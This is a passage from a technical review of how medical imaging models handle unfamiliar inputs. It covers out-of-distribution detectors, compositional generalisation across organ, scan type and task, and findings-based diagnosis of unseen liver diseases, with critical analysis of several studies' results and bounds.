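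Across the 50 networks, the share of images that the detector accepted had little correlation with accuracy. The correlation was statistically significant on only one of the four datasets, the real images taken from familiar angles, where it was between 0.30 and 0.36. On that dataset, the network above was still less accurate on flagged images (78%) than on the others (92%). Rejecting every flagged image would have removed 96 errors along with 336 correct answers. These results come from radar images and one kind of detector, so the numbers may not carry over to medicine, but they show that a detector can accept images the network misclassifies and flag images it classifies correctly.

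### Do detectors answer the wrong question?

Li and colleagues argue that changing the threshold or formula does not fix the underlying problem, because neither confidence methods nor distance methods test whether an image came from a different source. A confidence method measures how uncertain the model is about which listed label to choose, and a distance method measures how far the image's features are from those seen in training. Some of the evidence on confidence methods comes from familiar photographs that contain several objects. The model had low confidence on these because it could have named any of the objects, and confidence separated them from truly new categories with an AUROC of only about 0.6.

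Modelling how common each kind of image is in the training data does not solve the problem. Let p(x) be the probability of image x among familiar images, q(x) its probability among outsiders, and π the share of all images that are outsiders. By Bayes' rule, the chance that x is an outsider is

πq(x) / (πq(x) + (1 − π)p(x))

Suppose 2% of images are outsiders, and a certain kind of image makes up 1 in 1,000 familiar images. If it makes up 1 in 10 outsiders, an image of this kind has a 67% chance of being an outsider. If it makes up only 1 in 10,000 outsiders, the chance is 0.2%. The training data give the same p(x) in both cases, so we can't tell how likely a rare image is to be an outsider without knowing or assuming something about the outsiders.

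Larger models still have some of this difficulty. Li and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the features of both familiar and unfamiliar photographs, an advantage a real detector would not have. Even with features from a very large pretrained model, the classifier's AUROC on the hardest set was more than 5 percentage points below perfect. The researchers do accept that pretraining on many categories generally improves detection.

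They also point out that detecting unusual images can conflict with robustness. A detector should flag a change of scanner at a new hospital even if the change is harmless, but a diagnostic model should ignore it. In one of their experiments, training a network to be uncertain on outside images reduced its accuracy on altered images of familiar objects by more than 10%.

### The case for using them anyway

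By this argument, no detector can be expected to recognise every kind of unfamiliar input, but a hospital may only need one that catches particular mistakes, such as an image archive sending an abdominal scan to software designed for lungs. Rangnekar and Veeraraghavan designed a filter for such cases in *Tumor-anchored deep feature random forests for out-of-distribution detection in lung cancer segmentation* (2025). They started with a model that outlines lung tumours on CT scans. When given scans of patients with kidney cancer or chest diseases other than lung cancer, the model typically outlined false tumours with high confidence.

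Their filter takes the encoder's features from the areas around each supposed tumour. A random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, then classifies the scan as lung cancer or not. It can be trained on as few as 40 labelled scans, 20 with lung cancer and 20 without. The filter distinguished lung cancer scans from scans of kidney cancer and healthy pancreases with an AUROC above 0.99, and from chest scans of patients with a blood clot in the lung or a negative COVID-19 test with an AUROC above 0.93.

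This approach is consistent with the point about Bayes' rule, because the 20 outside scans supply information about q(x). It also worked on two patient groups absent from the filter's training, those with COVID-19 and those with breast cancer, with an AUROC above 0.94. This result is encouraging, but it is weaker evidence about diseases nobody anticipated, because the training data already included chest scans from patients tested for COVID-19.

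Whether a detector is worth using also depends on how many flagged images a radiologist can review. Suppose 20 of every 1,000 images show something outside the model's list, and the detector accepts 95% of the other 980, flagging 49 by mistake. With a miss rate of 5%, it also flags 19 of the 20, so the radiologist reviews 68 images to find 19. With a miss rate of 81%, as for the near tissue cases above, she reviews about 53 images to find 4, and the other 16 patients receive a diagnosis from a list that does not contain their disease.

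## Recognising a new combination of organ, scan type and task

A detector can only pass an unfamiliar image to a radiologist. A model could in principle do better on some of these images, because its training data included every part of the case, though never together. Suppose a model has learned from CT scans of the brain and X-rays of the lung, then receives a CT scan of a lung. The brain scans could have taught it how air, fluid and bone look on CT, and the X-rays could have taught it how pneumonia changes a lung. Combining this knowledge to interpret the lung CT would be compositional generalisation.

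A network may not be able to recognise a new combination of organ, scan type and task. An X-ray flattens the whole chest into one picture, with the ribs lying across the lungs. A CT scan shows the chest in thin slices, and pneumonia appears as a grey area in a nearly black lung, which looks unlike any image the network was trained on.

### Holding out one combination

In *Exploring Compositional Generalization of Multimodal LLMs for Medical Imaging*, Cai, Chen and colleagues (2024) ran the largest test of this kind discussed here. They collected 106 medical datasets and described each by its scan type (modality), body area and task. Merging datasets with the same description left 53 subsets, covering 11 modalities, 14 body areas and 13 tasks. They call the collection Med-MAT, after modality, anatomical area and task.

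Most of the experiments used LLaVA-v1.5-7B, a general model that accepts images and text. Its training data are public and contain few medical images, which matters because a model that had already seen thousands of lung CTs would have nothing to recombine. Each test went as follows:

(i) Choose a target subset, such as CT of the lung, and keep it out of training.

(ii) The model is fine-tuned on two related subsets that together contain the target's elements, such as brain CT scans and lung X-rays.

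(iii) Fine-tune another copy on the same number of images from subsets that share no element with the target.

The researchers then compared both copies with the untrained model on multiple-choice questions about the target. They included the copy trained on unrelated data because practice with medical images, or with the question format, might raise the score by itself. The table gives some of the results as percentages of correct answers.

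| Related training data | Target | Guessing | Untrained | Unrelated data | Related data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CT brain, X-ray lung | CT lung: COVID-19 or not | 50 | 47 | 50 | 81 |
| CT brain, X-ray lung | CT lung: type of cancer | 25 | 25 | 25 | 36 |
| X-ray bones, CT brain | X-ray brain: tumour or not | 50 | 49 | 49 | 91 |
| X-ray lung, CT brain | X-ray brain: tumour or not | 50 | 49 | 52 | 52 |
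| X-ray bones, CT lung | X-ray lung: healthy, COVID-19 or pneumonia | 33 | 30 | 32 | 28 |
| X-ray brain, CT lung | X-ray lung: healthy, COVID-19 or pneumonia | 33 | 30 | 32 | 42 |

The result for COVID-19 on lung CT is impressive because the model had no lung CTs in its fine-tuning data. The 91% for brain X-rays is higher but harder to interpret, because plain X-rays seldom show brain tumours and the model may have been separating the images by something else.

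### Guessing and small gains

The questions have up to four options, and the fewer the options, the more a model can score by guessing. A model that can answer a share s of two-option questions, and guesses the rest, scores s + (1 − s)/2. A score of 81% therefore means the model can answer 62% of the questions without guessing. With four options, a score of 36% means it can answer about 15%. The failed case in the table scored 28% with three options, which is no better than guessing.

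Cai and colleagues counted 37 of the 43 combinations they tested as successes, but they included any score above both controls, even by a single point. The median gain over unrelated data was 6 points, and 17 combinations gained at least 10. Some test sets were also small. For one target, diseases of the bones, the reported percentages match what 67 test images would give. If so, the rise from 37% to 43% is four more correct answers. The margin of error for a score on 67 images is about 12 points either way.

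The researchers ran eight of the experiments three times, and the scores rarely varied by more than 2 or 3 points. This shows that the random choices in training made little difference, but all three runs used the same test images, so repeating them does not reduce the uncertainty from having few images. That uncertainty could not explain the largest gains, since a rise from 50% to 81% would be far outside the margin of error even with only 100 test images.

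LLaVA did no better than guessing when the researchers fine-tuned it only on the lung CTs with and without COVID-19, scoring 49% on new images from that same subset. It scored 89% after training on all the larger subsets together. The lung CTs must contain information useful for this task, so the model evidently failed to learn it from that subset alone, perhaps because the training run was too short. Training on unrelated data might sometimes give a low score for the same reason.

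Cai and colleagues attribute most of their failures to tasks that need fine distinctions, such as telling COVID-19 from other pneumonia or grading how advanced a cancer is, which would mean the related data lacked something the target task needed. This is plausible, but it shows how coarse it is to describe data only by organ, scan type and task. Training on lung X-rays and brain CT raised accuracy on brain X-rays to 81% with one choice of datasets and left it at 52% with another, though both choices fit the same description. Until someone can say beforehand which knowledge two datasets share, the same explanation could be given for any failure.

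### Removing one element at a time

A model could gain from related data without recombining what it has learned. It might recognise COVID-19 on a lung CT just because it has seen lungs, with the brain scans contributing nothing. To check this, Cai and colleagues used two targets, lung CT and lung X-rays. For each, they trained on many related subsets at once, then removed all those that shared the target's scan type, all those that shared its body area, or all those that shared its task. They kept the total at 15,000 images.

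Accuracy fell substantially in every case. Removing the other CT scans, for example, hurt performance on lung CT even though the lung X-rays remained. This is better evidence for recombination than the paired experiments provide, because it shows that each element contributed. Training on all the unrelated subsets together left the model close to its untrained score, so variety alone was not enough. Training on the related subsets did about as well as training on everything except the target.

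The researchers also took the organ, scan type and task each from a different dataset. Accuracy rose in seven of nine such tests, and for one set of brain CTs it rose from 33% to 70%. However, these tests did not include a comparison with unrelated data.

Other models benefited less consistently. On the COVID-19 lung CTs, one pairing of related datasets raised LLaVA's accuracy from 47% to 71%, but Qwen2-VL-7B's only from 65% to 72% and Llama-3.2-11B's from 49% to 57%. Llama's largest gain was 22 points on grading cell images, from 10% to 32%. Because the questions had at most four options, random guessing would score at least 25%, so most of that gain only brought the model up to chance. HuatuoGPT-Vision gained between 1.5 and 41 points, but its medical training may already have covered some of the targets' elements. All of these models are small and date from 2024 or earlier, so their failures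 don't show that larger, newer models would also fail.

### When less overlap gives a better score

Singh, Ujjain and colleagues (2025) report a much larger effect in *CrossMed*. They turned four public datasets into 20,200 multiple-choice questions, fine-tuned LLaVA-7B and Qwen2-VL-7B on them, and averaged the two models' results. Accuracy was 83.2% when the training data shared two elements with the target, almost as high as the 84.3% from training on every combination, including the target. It was 48.7% when the data shared at most one element and 58.1% when the data shared none.

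Removing the last shared element oddly improved the results. Overlap scores for outlining a region followed the same order, at 0.75, 0.32 and 0.49, where 1 is perfect. Singh and colleagues present the 58.1% as evidence of robust compositional reasoning, but a model has nothing to recombine when no element is shared, so something else must explain that score.

The answer options may be part of the explanation. In one of the paper's examples, the question is whether an image indicates pneumonia, and the options are yes, no, an enlarged heart and effusion. A model could rule out the last two without using the image, because they don't answer the question, and then guess correctly half the time. For questions like this, 48.7% is about chance level and 58.1% is not far above it. Other questions have different options, so a different mix of questions could also raise or lower the score.

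The best result, 83.2%, came from questions with randomly chosen wrong answers. Accuracy fell to 66.3% when the wrong answers came from the same body area, and to 41.0% when they matched the target's scan type, body area and task. Much of the original score may therefore come from ruling out answers that belong to another organ.

A single shared element may also mislead the model. Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2025), in *When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?*, found a mild version of this with everyday objects. They trained CLIP, a model that matches images to captions, on photographs, paintings and other styles of picture. With no sketches in its training data, its accuracy on sketches of certain objects was 30.1%. Adding sketches of other objects that were possible answers in the test lowered accuracy to 28.1%. When the added sketches showed only objects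 that were never possible answers, accuracy rose to 36.9%.

Kempf and colleagues suggest that the model had learned the shortcut that a sketch always shows one of the objects it had seen sketched. A medical model might similarly learn that the answer for a brain MRI is always one it has seen with brain MRIs. But Singh and colleagues did not test this, and their 9.4-point gap is much larger than the 2-point gap for sketches.

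### Five combinations from four datasets

CrossMed is also too small to separate organ, scan type and task. Its four datasets supply only five combinations: classifying and outlining on chest X-rays, classifying and outlining on brain MRI, and classifying lung CT. All its brain images are MRIs, and it has no MRIs of other organs. If the target is classification on brain MRI, the only training data that share two elements with it are brain MRIs with outlined tumours. The model has already seen the same organ on the same type of scan, and only the task is new. This transfer is useful, but it is quite different from recognising a lung on CT for the first time.

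The CT results are also hard to interpret because the paper reports 72.0% for CT with two shared elements and 50.1% with at most one, but lung CT classification shares two elements with another combination only if "lung" and "chest" count as the same body area. The paper also reports 62.0% after removing the target's scan type and 58.0% after removing its body area. For brain MRI, both steps would remove the same data, and it is unclear how Singh and colleagues distinguished them.

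### A bound that does not follow

Singh and colleagues also offer a mathematical guarantee. Let R be a model's average error over all combinations of scan type, body area and task, and let r be its error on n training samples that share two elements with the target. H is the number of rules that training could have produced. Assuming that the three elements vary independently, the theorem claims that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

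R ≤ r + √(2(ln H + ln(2/δ)) / n)

A bound of this form is standard when the n samples are drawn at random from the whole distribution. Here they come from only one part of it, so the conclusion does not follow.

Suppose CT brain, CT lung, X-ray brain and X-ray lung each make up a quarter of all cases, so that scan type and organ are independent. A rule that is always right on CT brain and always wrong on the rest makes no errors on 10,000 brain CTs. If H is one million and δ is 0.05, the theorem's upper bound on its overall error is 6%, but its true error is 75%. More brain CTs would lower the bound without changing the true error.

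Independence describes only how often the combinations occur, so it does not ensure that a rule that is right for one combination is right for another. The bound by Ben-David and colleagues, discussed earlier, avoids this mistake by adding terms for the difference between the two domains. CrossMed's only evidence for recombination is therefore its measurements.

### Conditions for recombination

A valid guarantee needs some assumption about how the elements combine. The simplest is that their effects add up. Suppose an encoder has two features and gives an X-ray of a brain the values (2, 1), a CT of a brain (5, 1) and an X-ray of a lung (2, 4). For the brain, going from X-ray to CT adds (3, 0). If it adds the same amount for every organ, a CT of a lung must have the values (5, 4), and we can work this out without seeing one.

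*Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?* (Uselis, Dittadi and Oh, 2025) proved that if features add in this way, and the contributions of the different elements are sufficiently independent, seeing each element in two combinations is enough to recognise it in the rest. With ten scan types and ten organs, a linear classifier could learn from 20 combinations to name the scan type and organ in the other 80. One combination per element is too few. From only a brain CT and a lung X-ray, we cannot tell how much of the difference between their features comes from the scan type and how much from the organ. Med-MAT's paired experiments provided little more than this, so any success must have relied partly on what LLaVA had already learned.

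Networks don't reliably learn features that add together. Uselis and colleagues trained networks on simple images, such as coloured digits, that varied in two properties with three possible values each. Training covered six of the nine combinations. The networks were almost perfect on those six, but their accuracy at naming the digit fell by about 78% on the other three. In a harder version, where each value appeared in only one training combination, accuracy still fell by 60% to 80% even with four times as many training images.

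Training on more varied combinations helped much more. Once training covered over three-quarters of the combinations, accuracy on the rest exceeded 90% on most of the datasets, and the features had become close to additive. *Do Diffusion Models Learn to Generalize Basic Visual Skills?* (2026) also finds that, for image-generating models, the number of distinct combinations matters more than the number of images. A small set of scans covering several new pairs of organ and scanner would therefore probably help more with a lung CT than another thousand brain scans from the same machine.

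Large pretrained models already have some of this structure. CLIP and DINOv2, an encoder trained on images without labels, both did better on new combinations than networks trained from scratch, though they too improved as the training combinations became more varied. Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2026) later argued in *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models* that additive features are necessary for recognising new combinations under standard training, and that different properties must also vary along perpendicular directions. They found both only partly present in the models they examined.

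### When the meaning of a finding depends on the organ

Additive features can be used to identify the organ and the scan type, but a diagnosis may depend on how the elements interact. In *When does compositional structure yield compositional generalization?*, Lippl and Stachenfeld (2024) studied models that keep their features fixed and train only the weights used to sum them. They proved that if the similarity between two inputs depends only on how many elements they share, such a model's response to a new pair of elements is always the sum of two values, one for each element.

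This restriction matters on CT. Normal brain tissue is grey, and a dark area may be the scar of a stroke. A normal lung is nearly black, and a grey area may be pneumonia. Let +1 stand for abnormal and −1 for normal, and suppose the training cases are a grey area in the brain (−1), a dark area in the brain (+1) and a dark area in the lung (−1). Any sum of one value for brightness and one for organ that fits these three cases gives a grey area in the lung

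−1 − (+1) + (−1) = −3

The model would classify the pneumonia as normal with high confidence. It had learned about grey areas and lungs separately, but the correct answer depends on the combination of the two.

With three elements, such a model can also use any pair that occurred in training, so examples of lung disease on X-ray could provide the missing association between the disease and the organ. The model may still rely on a shortcut. Lippl and Stachenfeld trained deep networks on a task in which a context cue alone predicted two-thirds of the training answers, and the networks did worse than chance on the hardest held-out combinations. Their theorem does not cover networks whose features change during training, but these experiments suggest that such networks often behave like those it covers.

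Building the rule for combining parts into a network can help it handle new combinations. In *Compositional Generalization from First Principles*, Wiedemer, Mayilvahanan and colleagues (2023) trained networks to draw two coloured shapes from a description, using examples that varied only one shape at a time. An ordinary network drew the training combinations well, but over all combinations it did worse than if it had always drawn the average image. A network with a built-in rule for overlaying the shapes explained 95% of the variation over all combinations. For scan type and organ, the equivalent rule would have to describe how each machine shows tissue as brightness in an image.

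In *A Theoretical Analysis of Provable Compositional Generalization in Neural Networks*, Li (2025) derives a necessary and sufficient condition for provable compositional generalization. The network's structure must match the way the task is built from its parts, and each part must carry enough information without redundancy. This would be hard to verify for a diagnostic model because no one has a complete description of how a diagnosis is built up.

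### A wholly new organ

None of these guarantees covers an organ that is absent from training. Wiedemer and colleagues count a problem as compositional only if every element in the test occurred somewhere in the training data. A model that has seen CT scans of the brain and lung, and tumours in both, has two of the three elements it needs to recognise a kidney tumour on CT. It has not learned what a normal kidney looks like, and it cannot learn this by recombining the other elements.

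Med-MAT's closest test of a new organ removed every training subset that shared the target's body area. Accuracy fell considerably, but Cai and colleagues note that some ability usually remained when they removed an element. Even that drop probably understates the difficulty of a new organ, because Med-MAT lists "lung" and "chest" as separate areas. A training set without any "lung" images could still contain chest X-rays, which show the lungs.

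How well the model is likely to do on the kidney also depends on how one divides the case into elements. If "kidney" is an element, it is missing from the training data. If the elements are findings, such as a rounded mass or an area darker than the tissue around it, the model may have learned all of them from other organs.

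## Diagnosing an unseen disease from its visible findings

A model trained on disease names learns what each disease looks like as a whole. If its training data contained no lung tumours, nothing it learned corresponds to the words "lung tumour". A model can instead be trained on findings that many diseases share, such as a rounded shape, a blurred edge or low density. It may then be able to detect every visible sign of a disease that was absent from its training data, but to name that disease it needs a rule that connects the findings to it.

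### Concept bottleneck models

*Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) trained networks to predict a set of named concepts from an image, then to predict the label from those concepts alone. For knee X-rays, the concepts were ten properties that radiologists assess, such as bone spurs and narrowing of the joint space, and the label was the severity of osteoarthritis, graded on a four-level scale. Predicting through concepts did not reduce accuracy, with a typical error of about 0.42 grades compared with 0.44 for an ordinary network. One version needed a quarter of the data to match the ordinary network.

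Because the concepts have names, a radiologist can also correct them. Replacing two of the ten predicted values with the true ones reduced the error from more than 0.4 to about 0.3.

These models still need labelled cases of each disease to learn how concepts map to diagnoses. Suppose the chest classifier uses three concepts (a hazy patch, fluid and a rounded mass) and computes each disease's score as a weighted sum of them. It can learn from patients with pneumonia how much a hazy patch should count towards pneumonia. Without patients who have tumours, it cannot learn that a rounded mass should count towards a tumour, so it might detect the mass perfectly and still have no output for the disease.

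### A written rule in place of a learned one

Hou, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosis by Composition*, replaced the learned step with definitions written by experts. They used CT scans of the liver taken before an injection of contrast dye and at several times after it. Liver diseases differ in how quickly they take up and lose the dye, so the timing is often as informative as the shape.

Radiologists on the team reviewed published guidelines and drew up a list of 40 findings. They then defined each disease by two to five findings that must all be present. For example, hepatocellular carcinoma, a cancer that starts in the liver's own cells, requires

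(a) low density before the dye arrives,

(b) bright enhancement in the arterial phase, shortly after the injection, that is not confined to the rim,

(c) loss of that brightness later ("washout"), not confined to the edge,

(d) a capsule that takes up the dye.

Other diseases share some of these findings. Diagnosing focal nodular hyperplasia, a benign growth, also requires (a) and (b), but the other three findings are a sharp margin, even enhancement, and the same brightness as the surrounding liver in a later phase.

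The network learns to produce a map for each finding, which gives the probability that the finding is present at each of about 110,000 locations in the scan. To do this, it compares the image features at each location with a text encoder's features for the finding's name. A fixed formula then combines the maps for the findings that a disease requires. If these findings have probabilities a₁, a₂, … at some location, the disease's score there is

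S = (a₁e^(−βa₁) + a₂e^(−βa₂) + …) / (e^(−βa₁) + e^(−βa₂) + …)

This formula, called a soft minimum, is a weighted average that gives smaller probabilities much larger weights. Hou and colleagues set β, the sharpness, to 10. For findings with probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.2, the exponentials are about 0.0001, 0.0003 and 0.135, so the third finding gets 99.7% of the weight and the score is about 0.20, compared with 0.63 for an ordinary average. The formula acts like a logical AND, because the score is high only where every required finding is probable. The model's score for a patient is the highest score anywhere in the scan.

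To add a disease, one writes down its findings. The formula has no weights to train, so this requires no scans of the disease.

### Removing six diseases in turn

Hou and colleagues tested this on 15,609 liver CTs from one institution. For each of six diseases, they removed every scan that showed it from the training data, trained a new model on the rest, and tested whether it could detect the missing disease. They compared it with a matched model that had the same image encoder and training scans but learned maps for disease names instead of findings. At test time, the matched model received the name of the missing disease.

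Each cell in the table gives the findings model's result first and the matched model's second. The sensitivity figures use a threshold that gives 95% specificity.

| Unseen disease | AUROC | Sensitivity | Dice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hepatocellular carcinoma | 0.83 / 0.69 | 7% / 9% | 0.38 / 0.25 |
| Bile duct cancer within the liver | 0.93 / 0.83 | 58% / 11% | 0.39 / 0.35 |
| Metastasis (cancer from elsewhere) | 0.85 / 0.77 | 29% / 10% | 0.17 / 0.10 |
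| Haemangioma (benign vascular growth) | 0.84 / 0.78 | 24% / 17% | 0.33 / 0.13 |
| Focal nodular hyperplasia | 0.80 / 0.53 | 20% / 0% | 0.27 / 0.04 |
| Cyst | 0.81 / 0.69 | 26% / 10% | 0.06 / 0.02 |

The findings model had the higher AUROC and Dice score for every disease. For focal nodular hyperplasia, the matched model was barely better than guessing. But the findings model's sensitivity for hepatocellular carcinoma was only 7%, so at that threshold it would miss 93 of 100 patients with the disease. Its Dice score for cysts was 0.06, so it hardly outlined them at all. Even with every disease in the training data, the model's Dice score averaged only 0.31, so the other Dice scores should be judged against that average.

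The advantage in AUROC was much smaller against three published models that outline whatever a text prompt names. The best of these came within 0.01 for focal nodular hyperplasia and cysts, and within 0.07 for every other disease. However, Hou and colleagues started from released versions of these models, whose earlier training may have included the "unseen" diseases.

When the training data included every disease, learning findings raised the average AUROC only slightly, from 0.92 for the matched model to 0.93.

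### Detecting a lesion or identifying the disease

An AUROC above 0.8 in this experiment does not require telling liver diseases apart. Of the 1,563 test scans, 1,030 showed none of the listed lesions, so lesion-free scans made up at least 66% of the comparison group for any one disease. Suppose a model detects every lesion but cannot tell one kind from another. It would rank a scan with hepatocellular carcinoma above all the lesion-free scans and above half of the rest, for an AUROC of at least

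0.66 + 0.34/2 = 0.83

The findings model had the same AUROC for this disease, 0.83. Real models miss some lesions, so this score doesn't prove that it ignored the type of lesion, but it is weak evidence that the model recognised the cancer. Ignoring the type of lesion would also explain the 7% sensitivity, since other kinds of lesion could easily fill the top 5% of the comparison group. The evidence is much better for bile duct cancer, where the model had an AUROC of 0.93 and a sensitivity of 58%.

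The test on rare diseases has the same limitation, because all the comparison scans were free of liver lesions. The radiologists wrote definitions for liver abscess and hepatoblastoma, a liver cancer that mainly affects young children, and the researchers tested the existing model on scans from another institution. Its AUROC was 0.83 for hepatoblastoma and 0.89 for abscess, while the matched model's was 0.56 for hepatoblastoma and 0.83 for abscess. The definition of hepatoblastoma also overlaps heavily with that of hepatocellular carcinoma. It requires low density, (b), (c) and uneven density, so any hepatocellular carcinoma with uneven density would satisfy it too.

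A public collection of 482 scans is a stricter test because every patient has one of four liver tumours, so a model that only detects lesions would have an AUROC of about 0.5. When the disease was missing from training, the findings model averaged 0.64 and the matched model 0.59. The findings model did worse than the matched model at detecting hepatocellular carcinoma (0.58 against 0.62) and at outlining bile duct cancer (a Dice score of 0.14 against 0.16). Even models trained on all four diseases averaged only 0.74 and 0.72. Composition therefore provided some information about unseen diseases at new hospitals, but far too little to diagnose them.

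### Who supplied the abstraction

People did much of the abstraction in this method. The radiologists decided which 40 properties matter and which combination defines each disease. Most of the training labels also came from these definitions. The reports contained only about 1.2 findings per lesion, so Hou and colleagues labelled every lesion with all the findings required for its disease, then used a language model to add others from the report.

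The network learned to recognise the findings, which is an achievement because the same map has to work for lesions of different diseases. In Chollet's terms, though, the developers made the step from familiar findings to a new disease. A radiologist who looks up a rare disease in a guideline also relies on others for that step, but she can judge whether the guideline fits the patient.

The network also had to generalise to new findings, because each missing disease required at least one that had no labelled examples left in training. The network could locate such a finding only because the finding's name resembled those of findings it had learned. Cysts were an extreme case, because no other disease requires four of their five findings. That may explain the low Dice score for cysts, though every other model outlined them even less well.

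The findings model's advantage over the matched model could come from its richer training, from the expert definitions, or from both. It learned from 40 phrases and from details in the reports, while the matched model learned from a handful of disease names. Testing the same finding maps with the definitions shuffled between diseases would help separate these explanations.

The experiments also covered only the liver. The researchers cropped each scan around it and clipped brightness values to a range suited to it, so a normal lung would appear black. They argue that the framework could cover other organs with a longer list of findings and definitions. That is plausible, but the network would still have to learn how those findings look in each organ, and the previous section showed that the same shade of grey can be normal in one organ and abnormal in another.

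A written definition also exists only for diseases that someone has anticipated. For any other disease, the model could still show a radiologist where it detected, say, a bright rim and a blurred margin. This would be more informative than the chest classifier's three low probabilities, but it would not be a diagnosis.

Relying on experts raises the question of how much they agree. In *Radiologist-Guided Causal Concept Bottleneck Models for Chest X-Ray Interpretation* (2026), a single radiologist chose the 11 findings and specified how they relate to six diagnoses. The paper defends this by arguing that the findings are standard, but leaves testing on external data to future work.

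### When a patient lacks one of the findings

A guideline describes the findings in a typical case, but an AND rule requires all of them. Suppose a hepatocellular carcinoma shows the first three findings clearly, each with a probability of 0.9, but has no visible capsule, so the fourth has a probability of 0.1. The soft minimum is then 0.10, and the three clear findings barely affect it. If each of the four findings were visible in 90% of patients, independently of the others, all four would be visible in only 66%. Adding findings to a definition makes it more specific but excludes more patients who have the disease.

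Despite this, the model did slightly better than the matched model on diseases it was trained on, possibly because of the labelling. Every hepatocellular carcinoma in the training data was labelled "enhancing capsule", whether or not a capsule was visible, so the network may have learned to mark a capsule wherever a lesion looks like this cancer in other ways. That would help it diagnose atypical cases, but the map would no longer be reliable evidence that the patient has a capsule. The network can't learn this kind of correction for a disease that wasn't in its training data.

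Hou and colleagues acknowledge that richer rules could fit atypical cases more closely. For instance, a rule could require any three of four findings, but it would also accept more lesions of other kinds.

### Findings under other kinds of shift

Other studies have tested whether named findings help a model stay accurate when the patients or images change but the diseases stay the same, with mixed results.

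Koh and colleagues placed photographs of 200 bird species on new backgrounds, so that each species always appeared in one kind of place during training and another during testing. The error rate was 48% for a concept bottleneck and 63% for an ordinary network. Several species share a concept such as a black wing, so it appears on several backgrounds and the background predicts it less well. But Koh and colleagues caution against expecting an arbitrary set of concepts to help. If black wings appeared only against the sky, the network could learn to treat the sky as a sign of black wings.

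Yang, Gandhi and colleagues (2024), in *A Textbook Remedy for Domain Shifts*, tested diagnosis from visible findings on medical images. A language model used medical literature to write 150 yes/no questions, such as whether an X-ray shows ground-glass opacity (a faint haze in the lung). The final classifier combined the answers, and its training penalized weights that contradicted the language model's output on which findings support which disease. In the training data for each task, all the positive images came from one group, such as men or one hospital, and all the negative images from another. The test data reversed the groups.

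| Average accuracy (%) | X-rays, familiar | X-rays, reversed | Skin, familiar | Skin, reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned vision transformer | 96.7 | 17.0 | 95.6 | 47.6 |
| Same encoder design, trained on the concept data, no bottleneck | 86.9 | 55.1 | 88.9 | 59.1 |
| Concepts from medical literature | 89.7 | 58.8 | 86.0 | 70.5 |

The score of 58.8% is a large improvement over the fine-tuned network but still poor, since guessing would score 50%. On two of the five X-ray tasks, the concept model scored below 50%, which suggests it was still following the shortcut. The middle row shows that most of the improvement on X-rays came from training on the concept data rather than from the bottleneck. On skin images, the bottleneck contributed more. Two other kinds of concept bottleneck gave little protection, scoring 30.6% and 34.8% on the reversed X-rays. One also let ordinary features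 influence the answer, and the other chose its concepts using the biased training data.

In *Beyond Explanation*, Thapa, Quest and colleagues (2026) added a layer of 34 clinical concepts to an existing ovarian ultrasound model from the Mayo Clinic. The layer helped little on 644 out-of-distribution cases, where accuracy rose from 73% to 74% and the AUROC was 0.839 with the layer and 0.840 without it. Accuracy reached 75% after the researchers retrained the final classifier on examples in which changing concept values had corrected its errors. On familiar cases, the layer lowered accuracy from 89% to 85%, and the retraining did not raise it again. The layer used features from an encoder that the researchers left unchanged, so it could not recover anything the encoder had discarded.

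Correcting the concepts by hand may not solve the problem either. *Training-free Test-time Improvement for Explainable Medical Image Classification* (2025) notes that on out-of-domain medical images, such corrections often require specialist knowledge and do not consistently improve results. The gain that Koh and colleagues measured on knee X-rays came from using true concept values on familiar data.

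A model can recognise a finding correctly and still use it as a shortcut. In *Auditable CT phenotyping through report-derived radiological observations*, Wu, Witschey and colleagues (2026) described CT scans by their similarity to 376,194 phrases from radiology reports. They tested the descriptions on a type of chest scan absent from the image training. Linear probes for 221 diagnoses in the patients' records had an average AUROC of 0.709, compared with 0.662 for CT-CLIP, another model trained on scans and reports. The two models also differed in other ways, so the phrases may not explain the higher score.

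Wu and colleagues examined which phrases most closely matched each probe. The same phrase, about calcium in the aorta and coronary arteries, came first for 20 diagnoses, including osteoporosis, urinary tract infection and major depression. Calcium in the arteries becomes more common with age, as do several of these conditions, so the probes may have been using it as a sign of age. The match is for a probe as a whole, so it doesn't show what determined any one patient's result.

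Because the phrases are readable, the researchers could remove those with no clinical connection to a diagnosis and retrain the probe for that diagnosis. Across the 86 diagnoses where they did this, the average AUROC rose from 0.741 to 0.751, although it fell for 31 of them. They tested the probes on held-out scans from the same collection used for training, where a link between calcium and age would still hold. Any benefit from removing such a shortcut would be more likely to appear among patients of a different age range.

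## What pretraining carries from one organ to another

A written definition helps with a new disease only if the encoder's features already capture the findings the definition describes. Labelled images of most organs are too scarce to train such an encoder from scratch, so developers usually start from a pretrained one. How much pretraining helps with a new organ depends on what the encoder learned from earlier organs and on how many labelled images of the new organ are available.

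### How to train an encoder without labels

Self-supervised training replaces labels with a task made from the images. *Benchmarking Foundation Models for Mitotic Figure Classification* (Ammeling, Ganz and colleagues, 2025) describes two common versions. In contrastive training, the procedure takes two crops of the same image, alters their colours slightly and computes features for both. The encoder must pick out each crop's partner from a set that also includes crops of other images. The softmax formula turns the similarity scores between crops' features into probabilities, and the penalty falls as the true partner's probability rises.

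The other version, self-distillation, uses two copies of the network, called the student and the teacher. The student receives a small crop and learns to reproduce the teacher's output for a larger crop of the same image. The teacher's weights are a running average of the student's. Most recent encoders for tissue slides are trained with a refinement of this method that also hides parts of the image from the student and trains it to predict the teacher's features for those parts.

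Image-text matching works like contrastive training, with a written report or caption in place of the second crop. The encoder must pick out each scan's report from among those of other patients.

All these methods favour features that could be useful in many organs. To match a small piece of tissue with a larger one, an encoder can use edges, textures and the size and spacing of cell nuclei. Training on reports could add features that indicate disease. If reports on lungs and on kidneys both mention a mass, training favours features that go with that word in both organs. But the kidney report also contains the word "kidney", so the encoder can often match an image to its report by recognising the organ instead of the mass.

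### From everyday photographs to medical images

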